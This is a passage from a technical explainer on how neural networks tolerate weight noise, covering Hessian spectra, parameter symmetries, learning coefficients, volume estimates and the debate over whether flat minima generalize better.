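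The eigenvalues in the tail decline gradually without levelling off. Meterez and colleagues fitted the eigenvalue of rank i as proportional to i^(−α). They found α ≈ 0.65 for the Hessian and α ≈ 0.96 for its Gauss–Newton part, which leaves out the network's own curvature by treating the logits as a linear function of the parameters. With an exponent near 1, eigenvalues ranked around one million are about a tenth the size of those ranked around 100,000, but there are ten times as many of them, so each tenfold range of ranks adds about the same amount to the trace. Much of the damage from random noise therefore comes from millions of slightly curved directions, which are left out when the spectrum is described as a few large eigenvalues and the rest near zero. That description works well for the worst-case change, which needs only the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

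Resolving the tail took 1,200 Lanczos steps and about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 graphics processors. The same paper gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, which is about one part in 1.4 million for 1,200 steps and one part in 100 for ten. Measurements of much bigger models have used only about ten steps, which is enough to estimate the extremes of the spectrum but not the tail. *HessFormer* (2025) covers a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Granziol and Juarev cover an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, using texts of only 64 tokens, and call their largest result only indicative.

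Some eigenvalues are negative, so the loss curves downwards in the corresponding directions and a step along them can lower it. In the small networks of 2017, these eigenvalues were much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain them by picturing the loss as a valley with a level floor and walls that are steeper in some places than in others. Training noise keeps the network a little way up the wall, where it can lower its loss by moving along the valley to where the walls are gentler. In one of their experiments, the sum of the negative eigenvalues was nearly proportional to the training loss, so they disappeared as the loss approached zero.

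A language model's loss never gets close to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so we should expect negative eigenvalues to persist. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) had to correct for them in a 70-million-parameter model. Granziol and Juarev report extremely large ones in the 120-billion-parameter model and take them as a sign that it has not memorized the test text. But that text came from Wikipedia articles, and the model need not be near a minimum of the loss on those articles in particular. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues at least as large as the positive ones, but only after rescaling the parameters the way their optimizer, Adam, does. Adding equal noise to every parameter involves no such rescaling. Negative eigenvalues also lower the trace, so the trace can be small even when the loss curves strongly upward in some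 directions and downward in others.

### Noise in a single layer

The same cancellation happens inside the network. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs with a typical size of 1, so the input vector has a length of √4,096 = 64. The unit's weights have a typical size of 0.02, and we add noise with σ = 0.002 to each weight.

The error in the unit's output is the sum of 4,096 products, each a noise value times an input. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically 0.002 × √4,096 = 0.128. If the products all had the same sign, the error would be around fifty times as large.

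The output is the length of the weight vector (0.02 × 64 = 1.28) times the length of the input (64) times the cosine of the angle between them. That is about 82 times the cosine. If the weights and the input are unrelated, the cosine is typically 1/64, so the output is about 1.28 and the error is 10 per cent of it, just as the noise is 10 per cent of each weight. If the cosine is 0.1, the output rises to 8.2 while the error stays at 0.128, or about 1.6 per cent of the output. Training aligns weights with the inputs they need to detect, so their products add up, but the random noise isn't aligned with those inputs.

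The error of 0.128 is small relative to a large output, but it may be larger than the output of a unit whose weights are almost perpendicular to the input, since that output is near zero. Rounding errors behave much like this random noise as long as they are unrelated to the inputs.

### From layer to layer

An error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose each of a network's 32 layers adds an independent error of 1.6 per cent and passes on earlier errors at the same relative size. The total error then grows with the square root of the depth, to about 9 per cent. If each layer instead enlarges the relative error it receives by a tenth, the total exceeds 70 per cent. A small difference in how layers treat earlier errors can therefore determine whether the accumulated error in a deep network is harmful.

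Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have residual connections. Each block reads a running vector, computes an update and adds the update to the vector instead of replacing the vector. If an update is a tenth as long as the running vector, a 1.6 per cent error in the update is only 0.16 per cent of the vector. Over 32 blocks, independent errors of this size add up to about 0.9 per cent, if we ignore how later blocks respond to them. Later blocks could enlarge the errors, so the calculation shows how residual connections can help but doesn't prove that they do. Their effect on curvature is also in dispute. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) disagrees with several earlier hypotheses about how residual connections interact with the loss surface.

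Most transformers also normalize the vector, rescaling it to a standard length before a block uses it. If noise makes every entry 5 per cent larger, normalization undoes the change completely. It also stops errors from growing simply because the vector's entries grow. But it cannot undo a change of direction. An error perpendicular to the vector and a tenth as long lengthens it by only 0.5 per cent, so rescaling leaves nearly all of the error. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* found that batch normalization, a related method that rescales values across a batch of examples, brought the largest eigenvalues back into the range of the small ones. Language models normalize each token's vector separately, so the result may not apply to them.

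The layers also interact. When Granziol and Juarev ignored all curvature between different layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the product of the Hessian and a random vector was off by 94 per cent on average. But these interactions don't affect the expected rise in loss from small, independent noise, which depends only on the diagonal of the Hessian. We can therefore estimate that rise layer by layer and add up the results, but this doesn't work for a coordinated change to several layers, such as fine-tuning.

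At the end of the network, the remaining error shifts the logits. Shifting every logit equally does not change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. If noise typically moves the gap between the top two logits by 0.3, a gap of 0.3 reverses about 16 per cent of the time and a gap of 1 about once in 2,300 cases. A gap of 3, which makes the leading token 20 times as probable as the next, almost never reverses. Confident predictions also add little to the curvature of the loss. With two possible outputs, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one output. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99.

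### A guaranteed limit

These estimates describe typical noise. For any change at all within a given size, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, proved a limit on how far the gap between two outputs can move. Their theorem covers ordinary feed-forward networks with rectifiers or similar units. If each weight in layer k of an L-layer network changes by at most ε, and layer k is not the last, then

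change in gap ≤ ε · ‖z‖₁ · R(k+1) · … · R(L−1) · ‖w_A − w_B‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, z is the input to the changed layer, w_A and w_B are the final weights that lead to the two outputs, and R is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit of a layer. For a change to the last layer, the limit is 2ε·‖z‖₁. When every layer changes, the limit is the sum of the layers' limits, using the largest values each z could take.

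In the two-word network, let all eight weights change by up to 0.05. Changes to the first layer can lower the gap by at most 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075. They can also raise the sum of the hidden values h₁ and h₂ to at most 3.3, so changes to the last layer can lower the gap by at most 2 × 0.05 × 3.3 = 0.33. The gap of 1.0 therefore cannot fall by more than 0.405, and the answer remains A. The worst combination of changes lowers the gap by 0.375, which is close to this limit. Changes of 0.05 with random signs typically move the gap by about 0.17.

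Tsai and colleagues describe their analysis as tight, which fits this example, but the limit greatly overestimates random damage in wide, deep networks. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and randomly signed weights of typical size 0.02, R is at least 65, while a random error grows by a factor of about 1.3. The limit overstates the growth by a factor of about 50 in each such layer, and about 130,000 over three. It also becomes pessimistic as a worst case, because the errors in every unit of every layer would need to have the most harmful sign at once to reach it. The networks that Tsai and colleagues tested were much smaller, with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units for recognizing handwritten digits. By the same estimate, the limit overstates random damage by a factor of about 260 across the layers after the first. The theorem also leaves out normalization and attention, which transformers use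 to combine information from different tokens, so it gives no guarantee for a current language model.

### Where the quadratic picture fails

The quadratic expansion overestimates how much a large change raises the loss. When the weight from h₁ to A falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the expansion predicts a rise of 0.464, slightly less than the true 0.485. If the weight falls by 5, the predicted rise is 12.5 but the true rise is 8.7, because once an answer is badly wrong, the loss grows in proportion to the logit gap rather than its square.

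Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on program code and measured how much their loss rose on the original pretraining text. The quadratic prediction usually overestimated this rise. It was close when the fine-tuning steps were small and became less accurate with larger steps and with longer pretraining. The quadratic term was therefore a rough upper limit in these tests, but the tests covered the directions that fine-tuning takes, not random ones.

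Meterez and colleagues tested the approximation over a longer distance. They replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation partway through training, continued for up to another 10 per cent of the training budget, and checked whether the real loss fell as predicted. With batches of 64 sequences, an approximation made halfway through training failed almost at once, but one made at 90 per cent of training stayed accurate to within a tenth for a further 8.4 per cent of the budget. They also tried making only the network linear and keeping the exact loss function. Before the last stretch of training, this version usually held for longer, so part of the quadratic approximation's failure comes from the loss function. The training steps followed the gradient, so the experiment did not measure how large a random change the approximation can handle. The results suggest that the approximation works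 better for finished models than for half-trained ones.

The gradient also affects the loss, because it is never exactly zero. If the network with a million parameters has a gradient of length 0.1, a step of length r straight uphill raises the loss by about 0.1r from the slope alone, while a step along the steepest curvature raises it by 50r². The slope has the larger effect when r is below 0.002. For a random step of length 0.1, the slope would typically move the loss up or down by 0.00001 and the curvature would raise it by 0.000005, so about three in ten such steps would lower the loss.

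The gradient can be much larger for a single task than for the pretraining text as a whole. When it is, nearly half of all small random changes will lower the loss on that task, although most will lower it only slightly. This helps explain the many improvements that Gan and Isola found.

A benchmark score changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so its slope and curvature are zero almost everywhere. The expansion therefore cannot predict the noise level at which a score collapses.

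## Why do so many directions in parameter space have almost no effect?

Most networks have more parameters than they need to compute their function, so many changes to the weights cancel out or never reach the output. Even the two-word network has this redundancy. Adding the same number to both weights leaving h₁ raises the two logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the same is true of the two weights leaving h₂. Doubling the weights into h₁ and halving those out of it also changes nothing. And because h₂ feeds both logits with a weight of 0.4, it never affects the probabilities of A and B, so the two weights into it can take any value. We can therefore move the eight weights in five independent directions without changing either probability for any input.

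Large networks have the same kinds of redundancy. Some of it follows from the architecture, but most must come from what the network has learned and the data it receives.

### Changes that cancel exactly

A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the known symmetries of each common component. Every rectifier unit has a rescaling symmetry like the doubling and halving above. This symmetry is also why raw measures of flatness can mislead.

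Rescaling is a continuous symmetry, so we can rescale by any amount, however small. The equivalent settings form a smooth curve through the trained weights. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023) notes that at a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of exactly zero along that curve. But the curve bends, and noise moves the weights in a straight line, so even a step in the flat direction has a small effect. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 1.0 and an outgoing weight of 0.8. If the incoming weight rises to 1.1, the outgoing weight must fall to 0.727 to cancel the change exactly. A straight step in the flat direction takes it to 0.72 instead, so changing both weights by 10 per cent alters the unit's contribution by only 1 per cent. Raising both by 10 per cent would alter it by 21 per cent.

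Training also barely moves the weights along these directions. The gradient is perpendicular to every continuous symmetry, so if the training steps are very small, the weights never move along one. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the example of a two-layer linear network. The sum of the squared weights out of a hidden unit, minus the sum of the squared weights into it, stays at its initial value throughout training.

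Normalization adds another symmetry, since doubling all the weights that feed a normalization layer doesn't change the output. After the doubling, noise of a fixed σ is half as large relative to the weights, and the curvature falls to a quarter. This symmetry is only approximate in real models. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves these symmetries out of its main evidence because normalization layers include trained scaling factors and a small constant that prevents division by zero, and because residual connections add the unnormalized vector back in.

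Attention has many more exact symmetries. Each attention head multiplies one token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query and another token's vector by a matrix W_K to get a key, then scores the pair by their dot product. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged. So does applying any invertible matrix to the queries, as long as the keys are changed to cancel it. If the queries and keys have 128 entries each, these changes give 128² = 16,384 independent flat directions per head, of which 8,128 are rotations, according to the formula in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). The matrices that carry content from token to token have another 16,384 flat directions.

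A model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 such heads would get only about 34 million flat directions from attention, or 0.5 per cent of all directions. Many current models have fewer because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out most of the mixings, and because several query heads often share one set of keys and values. Exact continuous symmetries therefore cannot explain why nearly all directions are so flat.

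Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) derives this for any layer that applies the same nonlinearity to each unit separately. But we cannot swap two units by a small amount. In the two-word network, exchanging h₁ and h₂ moves the weights a distance of 2.97, almost nine times as far as the change that made it answer B. Halfway there, both units would have incoming weights of 0 and 0.75, so the output would no longer depend on x₁. A layer of 4,096 units has more than 10^13,000 possible orderings, each giving a copy of the same network, but these copies are generally too far apart in parameter space to affect how much noise any one of them tolerates.

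### Units and inputs that do no work

A rectifier unit whose weighted sum is well below zero for every input always outputs zero. If it has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, all 8,192 can change slightly with no effect, whereas rescaling gives a working unit only one free direction. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries, because neither rescaling nor swapping units accounts for them. They cite experiments in which hidden symmetries became more common in deeper networks and rarer in wider ones.

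Duplicated units also leave some weights free to change. Two units with the same incoming weights always have the same value, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and we can raise one and lower the other by the same amount. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the gradient never separates two units that share the same incoming and outgoing weights. The survey also reports a proof that, in networks with tanh, another common nonlinearity, one extra unit per layer connects all the reordered versions of a minimal network into a single surface. The extra unit makes this possible because we can gradually copy another unit into it and then reuse the original unit's place.

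Inputs that never vary also create directions with almost no effect. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that several pixels are never used in a set of handwritten digits, so the weights on those pixels can take any value without changing the output on that set. If two inputs are always equal, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount also changes nothing. More generally, 1,000 input vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions, so a unit with 4,096 inputs has at least 3,096 directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output on a text of 1,000 tokens. Those changes may affect its output on another text, so which directions are free depends on the data as well as the network.

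A language model's hidden states vary much less in some directions than in others, though they are rarely constant in any. A weight change that acts on a combination of inputs of typical size 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect it would have on one of size 1, and the loss curves a ten-thousandth as much in that parameter direction. This kind of redundancy produces directions with nearly zero curvature, which fits the long, gradual tail of the measured spectrum better than exact symmetries do.

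### Measuring redundancy by volume

Counting flat directions works badly when a direction is flat only while some other weight is zero. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures how quickly the volume of the set of good parameters shrinks as we allow less excess loss.

Consider two weights x and y between −1 and 1, and a loss of x² + y². The settings with a loss of at most c form a disc of radius √c, so for c = 0.0001 the area is π × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003. Now let x be the weight into a single unit and y the weight out of it, with an input of 1 and a correct output of zero. The output is xy and the squared error is x²y². This is at most 0.0001 when the product of x and y is at most 0.01 in size, which is true of a cross-shaped region around the two axes. In one quadrant, any y is allowed while x is below 0.01, and y can be up to 0.01/x after that,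 so the four quadrants together have an area of

4 × (0.01 + 0.01 × ln 100) ≈ 0.22.

That is about 700 times the area of the disc, and the ratio grows as the allowed loss falls.

| Allowed loss c | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

For a very broad class of smooth loss functions, the volume for small c follows

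V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ × (ln 1/c)^(m−1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number that usually matters less. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, so its area contains a logarithm as well as a square root. Because of the logarithm, the area shrinks only sevenfold between the last two rows of the table, although √c shrinks tenfold.

If a model has d parameters and the loss has positive curvature in every direction, each direction allows a range proportional to √c, so λ = d/2, its largest possible value. A direction with no effect lowers λ by ½, and one in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance lowers it by ¼. Models with λ below d/2 are called singular. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret 2λ as an effective number of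 parameters.

Cullen and colleagues worked out λ exactly for small networks whose hidden units square their sums. With K hidden units, each reading d inputs and feeding p outputs, the formula in the typical case is

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

unless the network is very wide. The −1 comes from rescaling. For a network that learns addition modulo 97, d is 194 and p is 97, so each hidden unit has 291 weights and adds 145 to λ. Rescaling lowers that figure by only ½, but an unused or duplicated unit can remove the whole 145. In these networks, as in transformers, exact rescaling is a minor source of redundancy.

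Rescaling the weights does not change λ, so it is more dependable than the Hessian for comparing functions. But a low λ is not the same as a high tolerance to noise, because λ ignores how strong the curvature is. The losses x² and 0.0001x² both have λ = ½, even though the second tolerates 100 times as much noise. A network whose loss curves very slightly in every direction would have the largest possible λ and might still tolerate a lot of noise.

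### Does the coefficient predict compression?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested whether λ is related to how coarsely we can round a model's weights. They reasoned that storing d parameters on a grid with spacing h divides the space into cells of volume about h^d. If a cell may be no larger than the region of acceptable loss, then for a permitted rise in loss of ε each parameter needs about

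bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

so a model with a smaller λ should need fewer bits. The argument compares only volumes. A long, thin region can have the same volume as a cell without containing it, so the formula is a guide and not a guarantee.

Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They took checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000 from models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to evenly spaced values. They looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. An increase of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by about 1.65.

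To estimate λ, they let the weights wander around their trained values under small gradient steps and added noise, while a spring-like penalty pulled them back. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

where nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. In a quadratic bowl without the penalty, each curved direction adds exactly ½, and a free direction adds nothing.

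Within selected ranges of checkpoints, the number of values needed rose linearly with λ̂, with an R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Models with a higher λ̂ also tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear with equal noise on every weight, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly gave the expected trend, except late in the training of the largest model. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

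The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities rise during training, so a close correlation within one model is unsurprising. Urdshals and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to include in the fits. They describe the straight line both as a fit to the number of values and as a fit to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. A plot of either could look straight over a narrow range.

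The estimates are also far too low to satisfy the formula. Urdshals and colleagues obtained λ values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and list this among the method's serious problems. At ε = 0.5, a λ in the hundreds would give the 6.9-billion-parameter model less than a millionth of a bit per parameter. Even the maximum, λ = d/2, gives only half a bit per parameter. The formula omits constants and applies when ε is very small, so the experiment can test the predicted trend but not the predicted size.

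The penalty may explain much of the shortfall. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the strength of the penalty, γ, to 300. If the loss is quadratic and the sampling is perfect, a direction with curvature H contributes

½ × 30H / (30H + 300)

A curvature of 10 contributes ¼ instead of ½, and a curvature of 0.1 contributes about 0.005. Well below 10, the contribution is proportional to the curvature, as it is for the rise in loss under random noise. The estimate may therefore mostly measure average curvature, and the correlation may show only that models with higher curvature tolerate less rounding. That would still be useful, but it would not confirm that exact or near-exact redundancy makes the models compressible.

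Estimating λ is also slow, taking about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor for one checkpoint of the largest model. The estimate depends on nβ, although in theory it should not. Comparisons between checkpoints estimated with the same settings are more trustworthy than any single value.

### The probability of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume itself. They asked how likely it is that freshly initialized random weights would behave almost exactly like a particular trained network. Their method goes as follows:

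1. Start at the trained weights and choose a random direction.
2. Find the distance r at which the average KL divergence from the original network reaches 0.01.
3. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N.

A direction with no effect would make the volume infinite, so each point is weighted by its probability density under the Gaussian distribution from which the weights are drawn before training. For Pythia 31M, a model with 31 million parameters, the resulting probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

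A region this small can still tolerate a lot of noise. Suppose that each of 31 million weights could vary over half of its initial range without harm. The chance that a random draw would put all of them within those ranges would be ½ multiplied by itself 31 million times, or about 1 in 10^9,300,000. But noise added to a trained model starts from weights that are already within those ranges, so it does no harm as long as it doesn't move any of them outside. Counting reorderings of the units as well barely changes this probability. Even a hundred layers of 4,096 interchangeable units, far more than Pythia 31M has, would multiply it by only about 10^1,300,000.

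The true probability is almost certainly higher than the estimate. For example, if a region extends a distance of 1 in half of its 1,000 dimensions and 10 in the other half, a random direction has components in both halves, and the short dimensions limit how far it extends. Nearly every sample therefore gives a distance of about 1.41. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the distances, 3.16, so a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1,000, or about 10^350. More samples hardly help, because rare long directions contribute nearly all of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They treat the highest estimate as the best one because a large overestimate is extremely unlikely, but they don't know how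 far it is from the true value.

A rough check suggests the gap could be large. A probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, while storing the model in bfloat16 takes only 16. Either the estimate is still much too low or the initial distribution is a poor guide to where trained weights end up, and probably both are true.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. In Pythia 31M, the volume dropped sharply early in training and then declined smoothly. Part of this decline may come from the parameters moving away from their starting distribution, which assigns less probability to distant regions. The decline alone therefore does not show that the model became less tolerant of noise.

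Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and the other on the same images with a loss that also rewarded poor performance on a separate set, which made it overfit. The overfit network had the larger volume early in training but the smaller volume by the end, even when measured on ordinary images that contained no information about the separate set. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the separate set also diverged strongly from the loss on ordinary validation images.

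The two approaches give very different estimates of how quickly the volume shrinks. In Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume scales roughly as the allowed KL divergence to the power N/2, an exponent of about 15 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues' estimates of λ for Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that using KL divergence instead of loss, or the Gaussian weighting, could explain the high exponent. Their method could also produce it regardless of how many directions are flat. Almost any random line has some component along a curved direction, so the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. The distance r at which it reaches the allowed limit therefore grows with the square root of that limit, and the volume, which scales as r^N, gets an exponent of N/2. The sampling method has the opposite bias because its penalty hides weakly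 curved directions. The true exponent for Pythia 31M probably lies between hundreds and 15 million, and neither method can yet narrow that range.

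## Is a flat region a sign of a better model?

Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better, meaning that they do better on new data. A common measure of generalization is the gap between a network's error rates on new examples and on training examples. Flatness predicts this gap within some groups of small image classifiers but predicts it poorly for transformers, and it does not seem to cause generalization.

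### From short descriptions to large batches

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected flat minima to do better on new data because they have shorter descriptions. A bound that McAllester published in 1998, and that Zhang and colleagues restate, puts numbers on this. Before seeing any data, we assign a probability P(f) to every function f that the network could compute. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every function that gets all of them right satisfies

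error on new data ≤ ( ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ ) / m

The reason is that a function with a true error rate of ε gets m examples right by luck with probability at most e^(−εm), and we can add up these probabilities over all functions. A function f with a description b bits long has P(f) = 2^(−b). If 10,000 bits describe a network that fits 60,000 examples perfectly, its error on new data is at most about 11.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At 100,000 bits the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it is useless.

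A few very flat directions do not shorten the description of a network's parameters much, because each parameter needs its own digits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore wanted a minimum to be equally flat for each parameter.

The idea attracted wide interest when Keskar and colleagues compared batch sizes in 2017. A batch is the group of examples that one training step averages over. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), large batches tended to lead to sharp minima and small batches to flatter ones, and the flatter networks did better on new data. But changing the batch size also changes how noisy training is. Zhang and colleagues cite several later papers that argue that adjusting the learning rate (the size of each training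 step) can compensate for the batch size. The experiments therefore found a correlation but did not isolate flatness as the cause.

### A bound that depends on noise

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the number of bits with the amount of noise that the weights tolerate. Let P be a distribution over weights that we fix before seeing the data, and Q a distribution that we choose afterwards. For weights w, let Δ(w) be the error rate on new data minus the error rate on n independent training examples. The derivation has four steps:

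1. For fixed weights, the training error is an average over n examples, so Δ is rarely much larger than 1/√n. More precisely, the average of exp(2nΔ²) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. The same limit holds if we also average over weights drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets.
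3. Moving from P to Q adds at most their KL divergence. The average of 2nΔ² under Q is no more than KL(Q, P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(2nΔ²) under P.
4. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

Together, these steps give

average gap under Q ≤ √( ( KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n )

Now let P be Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the starting weights, and Q the same noise around the trained weights. If the two points are a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2σ². With 60,000 examples, a distance of 50 and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is about 9.2, and the bound gives

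σ = 0.1: KL = 2,500/0.02 = 125,000, so gap ≤ √(125,009/120,000) ≈ 1.02
σ = 0.3: KL = 2,500/0.18 ≈ 13,889, so gap ≤ √(13,898/120,000) ≈ 0.34

The first limit is useless because no error rate can exceed 1, but the second is informative. If the network's error rate on the training examples is 2 per cent with noise of 0.3 in its weights, the noisy network's error rate on new examples is at most about 36 per cent.

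Flatness matters here because both error rates are measured on the noisy network. Setting σ to 100 would bring the limit on the gap below 0.01, but noise that strong would ruin the network, so it would do equally badly on training and new examples. The guarantee is useful only if the network still fits the training data under strong noise.

The limit on the gap is weaker for a language model. Suppose training moves each of 7 billion weights by about 0.02, a total distance of about 1,670, and the model tolerates noise of σ = 0.001. The KL divergence is then about 1.4 trillion, and the limit falls below 1 only with more than 700 billion independent examples. Language models train on trillions of tokens, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

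A sharp network can also generalize well, even though the bound doesn't guarantee it. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues note that a quantity can appear in such a bound and still rank models incorrectly. For example, the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a type of model can fit, typically correlates negatively with generalization error, the opposite of what its bound suggests.

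### The same function with a sharper minimum

The best-known objection, from Dinh and colleagues, uses the rescaling symmetry of rectifier networks. For example, a network with one input x and two weights can have the output w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Changing the weights (w₁, w₂) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the output the same for every x, so the two versions generalize equally well. The table compares them for an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, with half the squared error as the loss.

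| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output if w₂ rises by 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| Change in output if w₁ rises by 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Change in output if w₂ rises by 5% | 5% | 5% |
| w₂² times the curvature along w₂ | 1 | 1 |

Measured by the trace, the second version is 50 times as sharp. Larger factors would make it arbitrarily sharp, so any network that generalizes well has an equally good counterpart with a sharper minimum. Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help either. Dinh and colleagues proved that in such networks the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, because the set of equivalent weights extends without limit. They could not construct the same problem for a variant of Keskar's measure in which the search for the worst change is limited to a random subspace.

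This objection does not invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for both versions of the network. However, a bound that is too loose to be useful may only reflect how the weights happen to represent the function.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

The last two rows of the table suggest that the problem can be solved by measuring each change relative to the weights. The adaptive sharpness measure in *ASAM* (2021) scales the permitted change in each weight to that weight's size. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Petzka, Kamp and colleagues instead multiply the squared length of a layer's weights by the trace of that layer's Hessian. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using different batch sizes and starting weights. Their measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization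 gap. When they rescaled the layers of each network by random factors between 5 and 25, the correlation stayed the same for their measure but became very weak for the Hessian alone.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) introduced a later version of the measure, relative flatness, and explained when flatness should help. Changing a layer's weights in proportion to their size has the same effect as changing the layer's inputs. For example, if a weight of 0.8 receives an input of 2, raising either one by 10 per cent raises their product from 1.6 to 1.76. A network that tolerates such changes to its weights therefore also tolerates small shifts in its features, the values that reach the layer. This helps on new data if new examples have features close to those of the training examples, and if examples with nearby features have the same correct answer. A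 flat network that places new examples among training examples of the wrong class will still get them wrong.

Another reply to Dinh and colleagues is that ordinary training does not produce such lopsided weights. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks partway through training and found that their flatness quickly returned to a more typical value. This may be partly because plain gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. The lopsided version in the table has a curvature of about 100, so it is stable only with a learning rate below 0.02. Raw flatness could therefore track generalization in practice, though this reply does not show that it does.

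### Does flatness track performance on new data?

The strongest evidence that flatness indicates a better model comes from small image classifiers. Petzka and colleagues report their own supporting result and cite a large study by Jiang and colleagues (2020), in which measures based on flatness correlated with generalization better than the alternatives did. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation can break down when training uses Adam or Entropy-SGD instead of plain stochastic gradient descent. In their tests, generalization was better predicted by the probability that random starting weights would compute the same function as the trained network. This probability is a kind of volume, and rescaling the trained weights does not change it.

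Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a much broader test, using adaptive sharpness so that rescaling could not explain a failure to predict test error. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, and its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and found that the flatter versions consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches.

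The language experiment used 50 copies of BERT, an early transformer, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but on one set of trick sentences their error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04, so the sharper of two copies had the higher error in at most about 52 per cent of pairs.

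Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero training error. For the convolutional networks, sharpness correlated well with test error only among those trained with the same kinds of image distortion. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the logits first. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same kinds of distortion.

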